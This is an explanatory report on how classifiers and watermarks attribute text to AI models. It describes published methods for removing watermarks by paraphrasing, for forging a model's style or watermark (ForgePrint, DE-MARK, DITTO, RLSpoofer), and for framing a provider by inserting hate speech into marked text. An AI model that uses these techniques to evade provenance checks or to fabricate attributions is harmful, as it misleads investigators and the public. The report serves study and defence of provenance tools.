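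Disguising a summary this way also tends to make it less accurate. A separate language model checked 720 of ForgePrint's rewrites, covering 60 news stories, against the original stories and found 37.1% acceptable, compared with 75.4% when the larger model in the first stage rewrote the same summaries. The errors do not explain why the forgeries work, since ForgePrint reached its target about as often among the acceptable rewrites (70.6%) as among all those checked (69.3%). But someone who has the original story might notice the errors. No people judged the rewrites, so we don't know what a careful reader would think of them.

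### What a classifier's verdict is worth

Suppose a classifier says that Claude wrote a summary. Taking Yuan and colleagues' average accuracy as the rate for Claude, the probability of this verdict is 0.859 if Claude did write it. If another model wrote it, nobody is forging and the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong models, the probability is

(1 − 0.859) / 3 = 0.047

and the likelihood ratio is

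0.859 / 0.047 ≈ 18

If the alternative is a forger who succeeds 60.8% of the time, the ratio becomes

0.859 / 0.608 ≈ 1.4

An investigator who began with even odds would be about 95% sure that Claude wrote the text in the first case and about 59% sure in the second.

A better classifier would not help much if forgers kept their success rate. With perfect accuracy on untouched text, the ratio against a forger would still be only 1 / 0.608, or about 1.6. The ratios for each kind of document in the experiment show the same problem:

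| Material | Accuracy on untouched text | Forging rate | Ratio if nobody forges | Ratio against a forger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 86.5% | 70.2% | 19 | 1.2 |
| Scientific papers | 96.6% | 47.2% | 84 | 2.0 |
| Chat conversations | 75.9% | 58.5% | 9 | 1.3 |
| How-to articles | 84.5% | 67.4% | 16 | 1.3 |

For scientific papers, the possibility of forgery reduces the strength of a verdict as evidence from 84:1 to 2:1.

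In most cases, an investigator does not know whether anyone has forged the text. If q is the probability that a text by another model is a forgery aimed at Claude, the classifier will wrongly say "Claude" with probability

q × 0.608 + (1 − q) × 0.047

With q at 10%, this is about 0.10, and the ratio falls from 18 to about 8. At 50%, the ratio falls to 2.6. The value of q depends on who would gain from a forgery, which the classifier cannot detect from the text, so a verdict of "Claude" on an ordinary school essay is much stronger evidence that Claude wrote it than the same verdict on a document that would embarrass Anthropic.

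Forgeries are easier to distinguish from genuine Claude text when there are more samples from the same source. The classifier would attribute about 86 of a hundred genuine Claude summaries to Claude, compared with about 61 of a hundred forgeries. A customer who suspects a service can therefore test it by requesting as many samples as necessary. This doesn't help when someone tries to frame Claude with a single text, because they can choose the most convincing of many attempts.

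### Why Claude was harder to imitate

Forging worked much better for some target models than others. ForgePrint's rewrites passed for Claude 39.7% of the time on average, and for each of the other three models between 64% and 70% of the time. Claude might be harder to forge because its style is more distinctive, but these rates alone don't establish that.

Claude's style is probably not hard to imitate in itself, since ForgePrint's rewrites of news summaries passed for Claude about 70% of the time. On scientific papers, they passed only about 5% of the time.

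The failures on scientific papers probably occurred because ForgePrint learned its rewriting rules from news summaries and applied them unchanged to everything else. Another likely cause is that it could write at most 256 tokens, while the original models could write 500. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, Claude summarized a physics paper as an outline with headings, numbered points and bullets. When ForgePrint rewrote this summary to look like Gemini's, it deleted every heading and bullet and produced one dense paragraph. Three classifiers attributed the paragraph to GPT and the fourth to Grok.

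A tool that turns outlines into paragraphs can still disguise Claude's writing but will have trouble imitating it. Against one of the classifiers, 579 of 600 attempts to pass as Claude on scientific papers failed, compared with 147 of 600 attempts to make Claude's summaries pass for another model's. Yuan and colleagues tested neither rules learned from scientific papers nor a longer output limit, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the protection is weak, because a forger can easily add headings and bullets.

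The results for the other three models are further evidence that distinctiveness does not protect a style from forgery. The classifiers were 96.6% accurate on scientific papers, so all four models must have been easy to recognize. Yet ForgePrint's forging rate on those papers was 47.2% across all four targets. Claude's rate was about 5%, so the other three must have averaged about 61%.

The human experiment does not suggest that a distinctive style is safe either. Brennan and colleagues chose McCarthy partly because his style stands out, and amateurs who had read a few pages of it fooled a classifier up to 67% of the time. But the experiment included no plainer author for comparison, so it does not show whether distinctive styles are easier to forge. Settling that question would require varying how distinctive one model's style is while keeping the forger and the documents the same.

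### Classifiers built to withstand rewriting

Defenders can also train a classifier on more than untouched text, or train it in a way that makes it less sensitive to small changes. Kulatilleke, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *T5-CSBoost*, took the second approach. Besides learning to name the source, their classifier compares the embeddings of texts in groups of three, two by the same source and one by a different source. In its usual form, the penalty for each group is

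loss = max(0, d(text, same source) − d(text, other source) + margin)

where d is the distance between the embeddings of two texts. The penalty disappears once the text by the other source is farther away than the one by the same source, by at least the margin. Texts by one model thus end up close together. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes another detector that trains in this way and then assigns a text to the source whose average is nearest.

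Kulatilleke and colleagues report that their classifier withstands changes to words and letters better than earlier ones, even at 90% intensity, and also outperforms them on heavily paraphrased text and on models and subjects missing from its training. This helps against attempts to remove a fingerprint, but forgery adds the target model's habits, which are the evidence the classifier has learned to look for. A classifier can therefore be good at resisting removal and still be easy to fool with a forgery.

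Armstrong tried the other approach and added rewritten texts to the training set. A classifier trained only on originals was right 49.0% of the time on text rewritten in the style of a company filing. Adding examples of that style to its training raised this to 99.3%, so the rewriting had not destroyed the traces of the source. When the training included the other three kinds of rewriting but not that one, the classifier was right 83.4% of the time. All four kinds were fairly similar, and none was meant to imitate a particular model, so a determined forger might do better than these results suggest.

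The most obvious defence against ForgePrint is to retrain the defender's classifiers on forged summaries. Yuan and colleagues did not try this, but they tested a simpler change on the news stories. They added a fifth possible answer to the classifiers and ran them again on the same forgeries. ForgePrint still reached its target 70.4% of the time when the extra answer was "human", but success fell to 41.4% when it was the open model Gemma and 48.0% when it was Qwen, another open model. Many of the forgeries evidently resembled an open model's writing more than the target's, but the original classifiers could not attribute them to one.

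The attacker could also adapt to the Gemma-based defense, which cut the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' larger, Qwen-based version of ForgePrint to 19.0%. After further training that included Gemma's summaries, that version succeeded 69.3% of the time against the same classifiers. The attacker had no access to those classifiers, and its own classifier had not been trained to recognize Gemma. A defender would need to notice every such change, collect new forgeries and retrain.

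All these forgeries were short summaries, and the defender had only a few possible sources to choose from. Forging might be harder with longer texts or open-ended requests, but Yuan and colleagues did not test either. A longer text would give a classifier more evidence and a forger more habits to imitate. An open-ended request would leave the original model more freedom in what to say, and a rewriter that has to preserve the content could not easily change those choices.

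## Watermarks and how they are removed and forged

A watermark is a preference for certain words, like the house styles that Yuan and colleagues imitated, but a secret key and the preceding text determine which words are preferred. The model may favour "fast" over "quick" after one word and "quick" over "fast" after another, so only someone with the key can see the pattern.

### The green list

Much of the later research on text watermarks starts from the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced. It goes through the same steps for every new token:

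1. The model reads the text so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit.
2. The software combines the previous token with the secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and turns the scores into probabilities.
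5. It draws the next token from these probabilities.

The same previous token always produces the same split. A detector with the key can therefore rebuild every list from the text alone.

Adding δ to the green tokens' scores multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. A combined green probability of 50% then rises to 88%. The boost has little effect where the text is predictable. Suppose the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and everything else is green, the chance of a different word only rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that forbids red tokens. It is easier to detect, but it prevents the model from writing "Barack Obama" whenever "Obama" is red.

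To test a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, g. A writer who doesn't know the lists will hit green about γT times by luck, and the z-score measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Take a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green at each step, that contains 130 green tokens:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, so the detector would flag this one. About three unmarked texts in 100,000 should score above 4.

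The same share of green tokens is much stronger evidence in a longer text. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, z is 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. About one in sixty unmarked texts would reach 2.1 by chance, so a 50-token paragraph with 65% green tokens would be weak evidence of a watermark.

In the original experiment, a small model wrote about 500 passages of 200 tokens with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z-score of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Predictable text caused most of the misses. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the most predictable quarter of the passages, the detector caught all the rest. The missed passages were typically human-written text that the model had memorized and was more or less reciting.

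Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography scores another green token every time the name appears, but these repeats are not independent evidence of a watermark. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once fixes this.

### Changing the dice and leaving the odds alone

A green list makes the model use some tokens more often than it otherwise would. Gumbel-max sampling and SynthID-Text instead replace the usual random draw with one that a key controls. They are designed to leave the output distribution unchanged, meaning that, averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with the probability the model assigned to it.

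Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner presented Gumbel-max sampling for text in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens together assign each candidate token i a random-looking number r_i between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token a probability of p_i, the software writes the token with the largest value of

r_i^(1/p_i)

Suppose "fast" has a probability of 0.6 and "quick" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 for "fast" and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for "quick", so the software writes "quick". With a randomly chosen key, it has exactly a 60% chance of writing "fast". *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) points out that once the key and the probabilities are fixed, Gumbel-max determines the next token, while a green list still leaves it to chance. With Gumbel-max, the same prompt therefore always gets the same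 answer unless something else varies.

The detector looks up the r of every token in the text. In unmarked text these numbers average 0.5. In marked text they tend to be higher, averaging 1/(1 + p) for a token that had probability p. The average is 0.91 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 0.67 for one with 0.5. For a token that was almost certain, it is barely above 0.5, so such tokens carry almost no signal.

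SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme that Dathathri and colleagues described in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. In each round, every token has a score of 0 or 1 that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. Candidates are compared in pairs, the one with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random. The software writes the final winner. To test a text, the detector averages its tokens' scores, which should come to about 0.5 for unwatermarked text.

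The simplest tournament has one round and two candidates. With "fast" at 60% and "quick" at 40%, the result depends on the scores as follows:

| Score of "fast" | Score of "quick" | Chance that the software writes "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Average | | 60% |

In the first row, "fast" wins unless both draws are "quick", which happens 16% of the time. The four cases are equally likely across keys, so the average probability of writing "fast" is still the model's own 60%. But the written word has a score of 1 62% of the time, compared with 50% for unmarked text, and the watermark is this excess. If the model had given "fast" a probability of 98%, the figure would be only 51%.

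But a provider keeps the same key from one sentence to the next. Under a fixed key, the same row of the table applies whenever the same tokens come before the choice, so the model might write "fast" 84% of the time after a certain phrase, for every user. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that SynthID-Text reduces this effect by leaving out the mark when a context repeats. In the standard software, the record of past contexts starts empty with each new response, so the preference still recurs across conversations, and an outsider with enough samples can learn from it.

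Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text and, like other watermarks, is weaker on predictable text. Anthropic says it may fail on short or factual passages, as Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*. For example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work can only end with "Principia", according to a summary on the news site baeke.info (2026). Code has the same problem because it has to be exact.

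Test results vary just as much with the kind of text. In *MarkSec*, a comparison of attacks on watermarks, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two small open models generate text watermarked with SynthID-Text. With no tampering, the detector found the watermark in 192 of 200 continuations of web pages, but in only 113 of 200 answers to everyday questions and instructions.

### Removal by rewriting

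Changing individual words is an inefficient way to remove a green-list mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green. An attacker who changes 200 of them without knowing the lists creates about 200 red tokens, because each change has an even chance of turning that token red and the same chance of turning the next one red. The z-score is still about 19. An attacker who knows every list could create 400 red tokens with the same number of changes, which lowers z to 6.3, still far above the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that removing the mark requires changing at least about a quarter of the tokens.

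When each token determines the green list of favored tokens for the next, changing one token can affect two. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) therefore uses a single green list for the whole text and proves that this makes the watermark twice as robust to edits. But a fixed preference for the same words is closer to an ordinary habit, which an imitator could find by counting how often each word appears.

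Rewriting the whole text with a language model changes far more than a quarter of the tokens and doesn't require the key. In MarkSec's test on continuations of web pages, a plain instruction to rephrase the text removed the green-list mark in 67–88% of the texts where it had been detectable, depending on which of three models had written them. For SynthID-Text, the range was 81–97%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also had an automatic grader check whether the rewritten text was still acceptable, and this made the simplest attack, rather than a more elaborate one, look most useful to a plagiarist. On SynthID-Text, with two of the models, simple rephrasing removed the mark from 178 of 192 texts, and 170 of the results were acceptable. The more elaborate attack, which used the marked model's word probabilities to replace suspicious tokens, removed the mark from 186 of 191 texts but left only 49 acceptable.

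In another comparison, *DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how well detectors separate marked from unmarked text after GPT-4.1 paraphrases the marked text. It reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On news text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was close to 1 for all three schemes before paraphrasing. Afterward, it was 0.87 for the green list, 0.71 for Gumbel-max and 0.61 for SynthID-Text. The green list may do better because it biases the model's word choices more strongly, but each scheme ran at its own settings, and a different strength could change the order.

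Anthropic concedes that Claude's watermark can be removed. According to baeke.info, a complete rewrite removes it, but light editing probably does not. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has already released a tool meant to remove it.

### Three ways to forge a watermark

If nobody forges watermarks, a watermark is much stronger evidence of origin than a style. With the figures from the original green-list experiment, the detector is about 33,000 times as likely to flag a text by the model as one by an ordinary writer (0.984 / 0.00003). The ratio for a classifier's verdict on Claude's style was about 18. But if the other possible author is a forger whose texts the detector flags 98% of the time, the watermark's ratio also falls to about 1.

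In the easiest forgery, the forger asks the model for something harmless, then changes a few words or adds a paragraph and leaves the rest unchanged. This requires no knowledge of the watermark, but the forger has to build on what the model wrote.

A forger who wants to watermark their own text has to learn the watermark's pattern. One way is to query the model many times and infer which words it favours after which others. In MarkSec, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested two such methods, DE-MARK and JSV, on a Llama model with a green-list watermark, at four settings and with 100 forged texts each. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the DE-MARK forgeries, but only 47% to 64% were both accepted and of acceptable quality compared with the model's genuine text. The detector accepted at most 1% of the JSV forgeries.

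These are small tests of one kind of watermark, and MarkSec's setup gave DE-MARK access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. Still, they show that removing a watermark and forging one are largely separate problems. At the two settings where the green list depended on three preceding tokens instead of one, DE-MARK did not remove the mark from any text, but its forgeries passed almost every time.

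The remaining approach is to train a model on watermarked text, because the model partly picks up the mark. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect in an attack. The researchers trained a small open model on about 10,000 marked texts from a target model and compared its token scores before and after training. Averaging the score differences over many contexts should mostly cancel out differences in knowledge and leave the watermark's preferences. They then amplified these preferences and added them to the original small model's token scores as it generated text. The attacker does not need to know which watermark the target uses.

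An, Park and colleagues set the detector to flag one unmarked text in a thousand. On book reports with a green-list mark, it flagged 51% of the forgeries of the larger of two target models, compared with 65% of that model's genuine texts. For the smaller target, it flagged 97% of the forgeries and only 74% of the genuine texts. A forgery can carry more of the mark than a genuine text because the forger decides how strongly to apply the pattern. When the forger trained on marked text but skipped the amplifying step, the detector flagged only 19% of the forgeries of the larger target, instead of 51%.

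DITTO also worked on SynthID-Text, but only in some of the tests. On creative writing, the detector flagged 80% of the forgeries and 96% of the larger target's genuine texts. On book reports, it flagged 8% of the forgeries for one target and 1% for the other, rates barely different from those for unmarked text. An, Park and colleagues conclude that the attack can learn any watermark, which is more than these results support.

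They also judged quality mainly by perplexity, which measures how predictable another model finds a text but is a poor measure of whether the text means what the forger intended. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) required each attack to rewrite an unmarked text so that the detector accepted it and the meaning stayed roughly the same. For one variant of the green list, the detector accepted 94.3% of DITTO's rewrites, but only 56.0% also kept the meaning.

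RLSpoofer, the attack that Huang and colleagues built, needs far less data. It trains a small model on 100 pairs, each consisting of an unmarked text and a version that the watermarked model has rewritten. The training rewards words that are more likely in the marked version than in the original, and gives more weight to places where several words would do. It also rewards keeping the meaning. The attacker has no access to the key or the detector. The table compares it with ordinary distillation on 10,000 pairs, using the same 4-billion-parameter model, and counts only rewrites that both passed the detector and kept the meaning:

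| Watermark | Distillation, 10,000 pairs | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original green list | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| One fixed green list | 28.0% | 54.8% |
| SWEET, a green list used only where the next word is uncertain | 37.3% | 52.3% |
| EWD, a green list whose detector gives uncertain words more weight | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| PF-Watermark, a keyed sampling rule | 6.0% | 62.0% |
| PMark, a keyed choice based on meaning | 21.5% | 36.3% |

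On the original green list, RLSpoofer succeeded about as often as distillation but needed less data. Its gain was much larger on PF-Watermark, which is designed to leave the output distribution unchanged, where success rose from 6.0% to 62.0%. Huang and colleagues explain that a fixed key still shifts the words in any actual collection of texts, which leaves a pattern that can be learned.

However, the PF-Watermark result looks fragile. When Huang and colleagues varied the amount of training data, forgery succeeded 20.8% of the time with 50 pairs, 60.8% with 100 and 25.3% with 200, whereas success on the two green-list variants rose steadily with more data. A model trained to forge SWEET also succeeded 47% of the time against PF-Watermark. The two watermarks work so differently that learning to forge one should hardly help with forging the other, so some of these texts may have passed for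 reasons other than the model having learned a secret pattern. SynthID-Text was not among the six schemes.

Forgers can also query the detector, changing a text until it is identified as watermarked. Huang and colleagues count this as a separate kind of attack and consider it impractical where the detector is not available. A provider can make the attack harder by restricting access to the detector, but then fewer people can check whether a text is watermarked.

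### How a durable mark incriminates the provider

Suppose someone takes the 200-token text from the z-score example, with its 130 green tokens, and inserts 20 tokens of hate speech. About ten of the new tokens will be green by luck, so the detector now counts 140 out of 220:

z = (140 − 110) / √55 ≈ 4.05

The score is still above 4. The inserted words dilute the mark slightly, but the surplus of 30 green tokens remains, and the detector cannot show that it comes from the original words. The provider's own test now links its model to a text containing hate speech.

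An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, watermarked texts with a green list and tested detection after three kinds of edits. A harmless paraphrase reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.73, while reversing the text's sentiment reduced it only to 0.99 and inserting hate speech left it at 1.00. The watermark was easier to detect after the malicious edits than after the harmless one because a paraphrase changes most of the words and an insertion changes very few.

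Pang and colleagues pointed out that a watermark that survives editing can also survive edits that change the text's meaning. Making the mark stronger or weaker doesn't resolve this, because inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning, while a good paraphrase preserves it even though nearly every word changes. A watermark has to depend on the text's meaning if it is to survive the paraphrase but disappear when "not" is inserted.

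An, Liu and colleagues trained such a mark. A small neural network chooses the green list based on the text's meaning. Training rewards the network when the mark survives a paraphrase and when it disappears after someone reverses the text's sentiment or inserts hate speech. On the same material, the AUC was 0.95 after paraphrasing, 0.32 after sentiment edits and 0.01 after hate speech was inserted. A value below 0.5 means the edited texts usually score lower than unmarked ones. On unedited text, the AUC was 0.97, slightly lower than for the ordinary green list.

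DualGuard is designed to preserve evidence of tampering, whereas An, Liu and colleagues let the watermark disappear. DualGuard's neural network produces a standard set and a second set of word preferences, which are nearly the same when the text so far is harmless and very different when it is malicious. At regular intervals as the model writes, the software checks whether the text is malicious, and uses the second set if it is and the standard set if not.

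The detector later makes the same check on the finished text. If it finds malicious content, it tests whether the words follow the second set of preferences. If they do, the model probably wrote the malicious text, perhaps because a user had tricked it. If they don't, somebody probably turned a harmless text into a malicious one afterwards. This distinction matters to a provider because a detector that reported "no watermark" for every offensive text would miss the ones the model did write.

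Li, Ren and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.93 for detecting tampered texts and 0.87 for telling whether malicious content came from the model or from an attacker. But with the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 5% of texts, DualGuard caught between 26% and 78% of the tampered ones, depending on the model and the material. Both defences learned from hostile or offensive edits. Changing a date or a drug dose doesn't alter a text's tone, and neither paper shows that its defence would detect such an edit.

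In signature-based schemes, the provider's software generates a passage, computes a digital signature for it and encodes the signature's bits in the word choices of the next passage. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. Training on marked output doesn't help a forger, because each signature is valid only for the passage it was computed from.

This approach requires a lot of text. A common type of signature has 512 bits. If the software could hide one bit in every four tokens, the signature alone would take up about 2,000 tokens, more than most chat answers contain. Like any digital signature, it also becomes invalid after any edit, which protects the provider from blame for words someone else inserted but lets plagiarists avoid detection by changing the text.

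### What companies deploy and what the law requires

Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026 have supported marking from the start, according to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. United Nations University notes that Anthropic applies the mark worldwide, in the chat interface, in Claude Code and in the service that other companies build on. Anthropic is adding support to older models, and Desyatirikov found that by November 8 the company's list included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

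Google's SynthID watermarks text as well as images, audio and video. OpenAI began adding SynthID marks to its images in May 2026, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

Anthropic has not published the settings of Claude's watermark and limits access to the detector to groups such as selected companies that have to check marks on their own Claude output. Desyatirikov therefore tested whether an outsider could detect the mark without the key, using a published test that had worked on models researchers watermarked themselves. The test found no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

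Experiments on an open model showed one way this can happen. The test has the model copy a number from the prompt and then choose a word. If the watermarking software counts the prompt as part of the text so far, it treats the copied number as a repeated context and omits the watermark where the test checks for it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software does this.

In a redesigned test, Claude had to join the spaced-out digits of a forty-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in the last digit, so a watermark tied to the preceding tokens should make the choice of fruit depend on that digit. The probability of the favoured fruit varied between digits by 0.57 on Fable, but by only 0.07 on Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 on Sonnet 5, two models that Anthropic was not yet marking.

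The result was still inconclusive by the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more often than others. An unmarked open model showed a variation of 0.59 in a similar test. After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's without refusing any requests. That makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but an outsider would have trouble proving it.

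Anthropic began marking its text because of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The article requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to make sure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can show that it complies. About 190 companies and organizations had signed the code by the end of July, according to TechWyse's *Anthropic Embeds Invisible Watermarks in All Claude Text*, and signatories to the part on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

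Whoever publishes the text has a separate and much narrower duty. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, publishers generally have to disclose that text is AI-generated only if it informs the public about certain topics of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The marks therefore don't match the legal duties. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's mark can flag an email that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts, while an entirely AI-written article can appear without a label. The proofreading problem may be smaller than it sounds, because when Claude corrects a few commas, nearly every word is already settled and few word choices are left to carry the mark. Heavier editing leaves more of them.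 According to baeke.info, the detector can indicate that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European duty. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text, so it alone would not have required Claude's watermark.

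China's labelling rules have applied since September 2025 and cover text. They require a label that users can see, such as a notice at the beginning or end of the text, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. They encourage but don't require watermarks in the content itself. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, conceal or forge the labels.

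## How a style passes to a model trained on it

A forger has to work to imitate a model's habits, but a model trained on another model's output picks them up without anyone intending it. In distillation, researchers call the existing model the teacher and the new one the student. The developer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them token by token, which means reducing

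loss = −Σ log p(next token | tokens so far)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The sum covers every token, whether it belongs to the substance of the answer or only to the teacher's manner. Suppose the teacher answered a question with "Certainly! 7 × 8 is 56." If the student gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.01 and "56" a probability of 0.5, the opening word adds 4.6 to the loss and the correct product adds only 0.7. Training on this answer will do more to make the student open with "Certainly" than to improve its multiplication.

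A student model can learn many skills and habits from a teacher model's reasoning text, mostly because there is so much of it. A final answer of "56" shows only the result, while a page of working also shows every step and the teacher's usual ways of wording a step, dropping an approach and checking a result. A few thousand examples can be enough to improve the student's math. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 2,400 pieces of reasoning by a larger one, and the small model's score on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 64.5% to 75.5%.

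Many providers now hide their models' reasoning for this reason. This works poorly, according to Chang, Elsahar and colleagues in *Watermark Basins* (2026). They cite one group that extracted hidden reasoning from encrypted parts of the answers and another that expanded answers and short summaries into substitutes nearly as useful for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which distillers prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

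### Students that share a teacher

Sun and colleagues tested how far a model's style depends on its training text. They trained two raw models from different companies, Llama and Gemma, on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

They also did the reverse, collecting answers from the instruction-trained versions of Llama and Gemma and training a separate copy of the same raw Qwen model on each set. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

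Together, the results show that the training text affected style more than the choice of model trained on it. The experiment compared students only with each other, so it doesn't show how often a classifier would mistake a student for its teacher. It also used ordinary chat answers, while the watermark experiments mostly used reasoning.

### A watermark as an inherited habit

A student model can learn a watermark's word preferences like any other pattern in its training text. If the teacher's key makes "fast" more common than "quick" after a certain phrase, the student trains on more examples of "fast" there and becomes slightly more likely to write it. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive because it leaves a trace in models trained on the watermarked text. DITTO uses this effect to forge watermarks, and a provider can use the same effect to find out who trained on its model's output.

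The basic test counts the words that the key favours, but in the student's writing instead of the teacher's. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a version for green lists. The provider has the student continue n different passages by one token and measures g, the share of green tokens among them. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the probability that a model with no connection to the key would reach g by luck is at most

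p = e^(−2n(g − γ)²)

If a student model writes a green token 52% of the time when half the vocabulary is green, the p-value is 0.45 with 1,000 passages, which is no evidence, but 0.0003 with 10,000. A bias far too weak to detect in a single answer can therefore become strong evidence if the provider can ask enough questions.

Two models can both often use bullet points and the word "certainly" for many reasons, but there is no reason for a model that never trained on marked text to favor the words that one company's random key selected.

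### Testing a student on its own training text

TextSeal, a watermark that researchers at Meta published in May 2026, is a form of Gumbel-max sampling that switches at random between two keys so that the same question can get different answers. Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter teacher model solve math problems with TextSeal, plain Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text or no watermark. For each of these four conditions, they trained a separate copy of the student, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the teacher's correct solutions to problems the student couldn't already solve.

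To look for the watermark, they fed each training example back into the student and recorded which token it gave the highest probability at each point. They counted each repeated context only once, because a student can copy a favoured word from earlier in the same text without having learned to favour it. This left 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions per watermark.

All three watermarks passed to the student. For TextSeal, the probability that a bias this strong would arise by chance was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to places where several words would fit, and 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ when it weighted all places equally. TextSeal had an advantage over Gumbel-max because more of its solutions passed the filter. When the number of solutions was equal, Gumbel-max left the stronger trace. The result for SynthID-Text matters most in practice because Claude's watermark is a version of it.

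The watermark did not degrade the training text. Student models trained on watermarked solutions scored between 75.2% and 79.9% on the grade-school problems, compared with 75.5% for the student trained on unwatermarked solutions. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, human judges saw no difference in quality between text with and without TextSeal.

But few investigators could run this test on a rival's model. They would need the student's prediction at every point of a text they supply, which is easy to get when a company has published its model's weights and often impossible when it only sells answers. They would also need the text the student trained on. A provider that keeps its old answers and knows which accounts the rival used would have most of that text, but it would then already know much about the copying.

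### Marks that a student learns more easily

Xu and colleagues' February 2026 method doesn't require the training text, only passages on similar subjects. The student can be a closed model that returns only answers, though the provider then needs more answers. To make up for the weaker evidence, the method plants a mark that a student is more likely to learn.

An ordinary green list adds the same amount to the score of every green token, including absurd ones. Xu and colleagues use a small stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy, and change each token's score in proportion to

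q × (1 − L) if the token is green

−q × L if it is red

where q is the proxy's probability for the token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "fast" 0.5, "quick" 0.3 and "rapid" 0.2, and only "quick" is red. L is then 0.7, so "fast" gets 0.15, "rapid" gets 0.06 and "quick" gets −0.21. A green token that makes no sense in the sentence has a q near zero and gets almost nothing. The method concentrates the change on plausible words, which do less damage to the text and have more effect on a student.

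This lowered the p-value from 0.09 with an ordinary green list to 0.01, at equal teacher accuracy on math problems. A p-value of 0.01 is still weak grounds for an accusation, since up to one in a hundred models not trained on the teacher's output could score as high by chance. The advantage also held for dialogue and code, and for a student from a different model family than the proxy.

The mark still makes the teacher less accurate. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues used a green-list boost that multiplies a green token's odds by about 1,100, and the teacher solved only 47% of the problems, compared with 52% under their own method at a similar strength. They expect providers to mark only answers to requests that look like distillation, so that ordinary customers get unmarked answers. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and the evidence weakens as the marked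 share shrinks.

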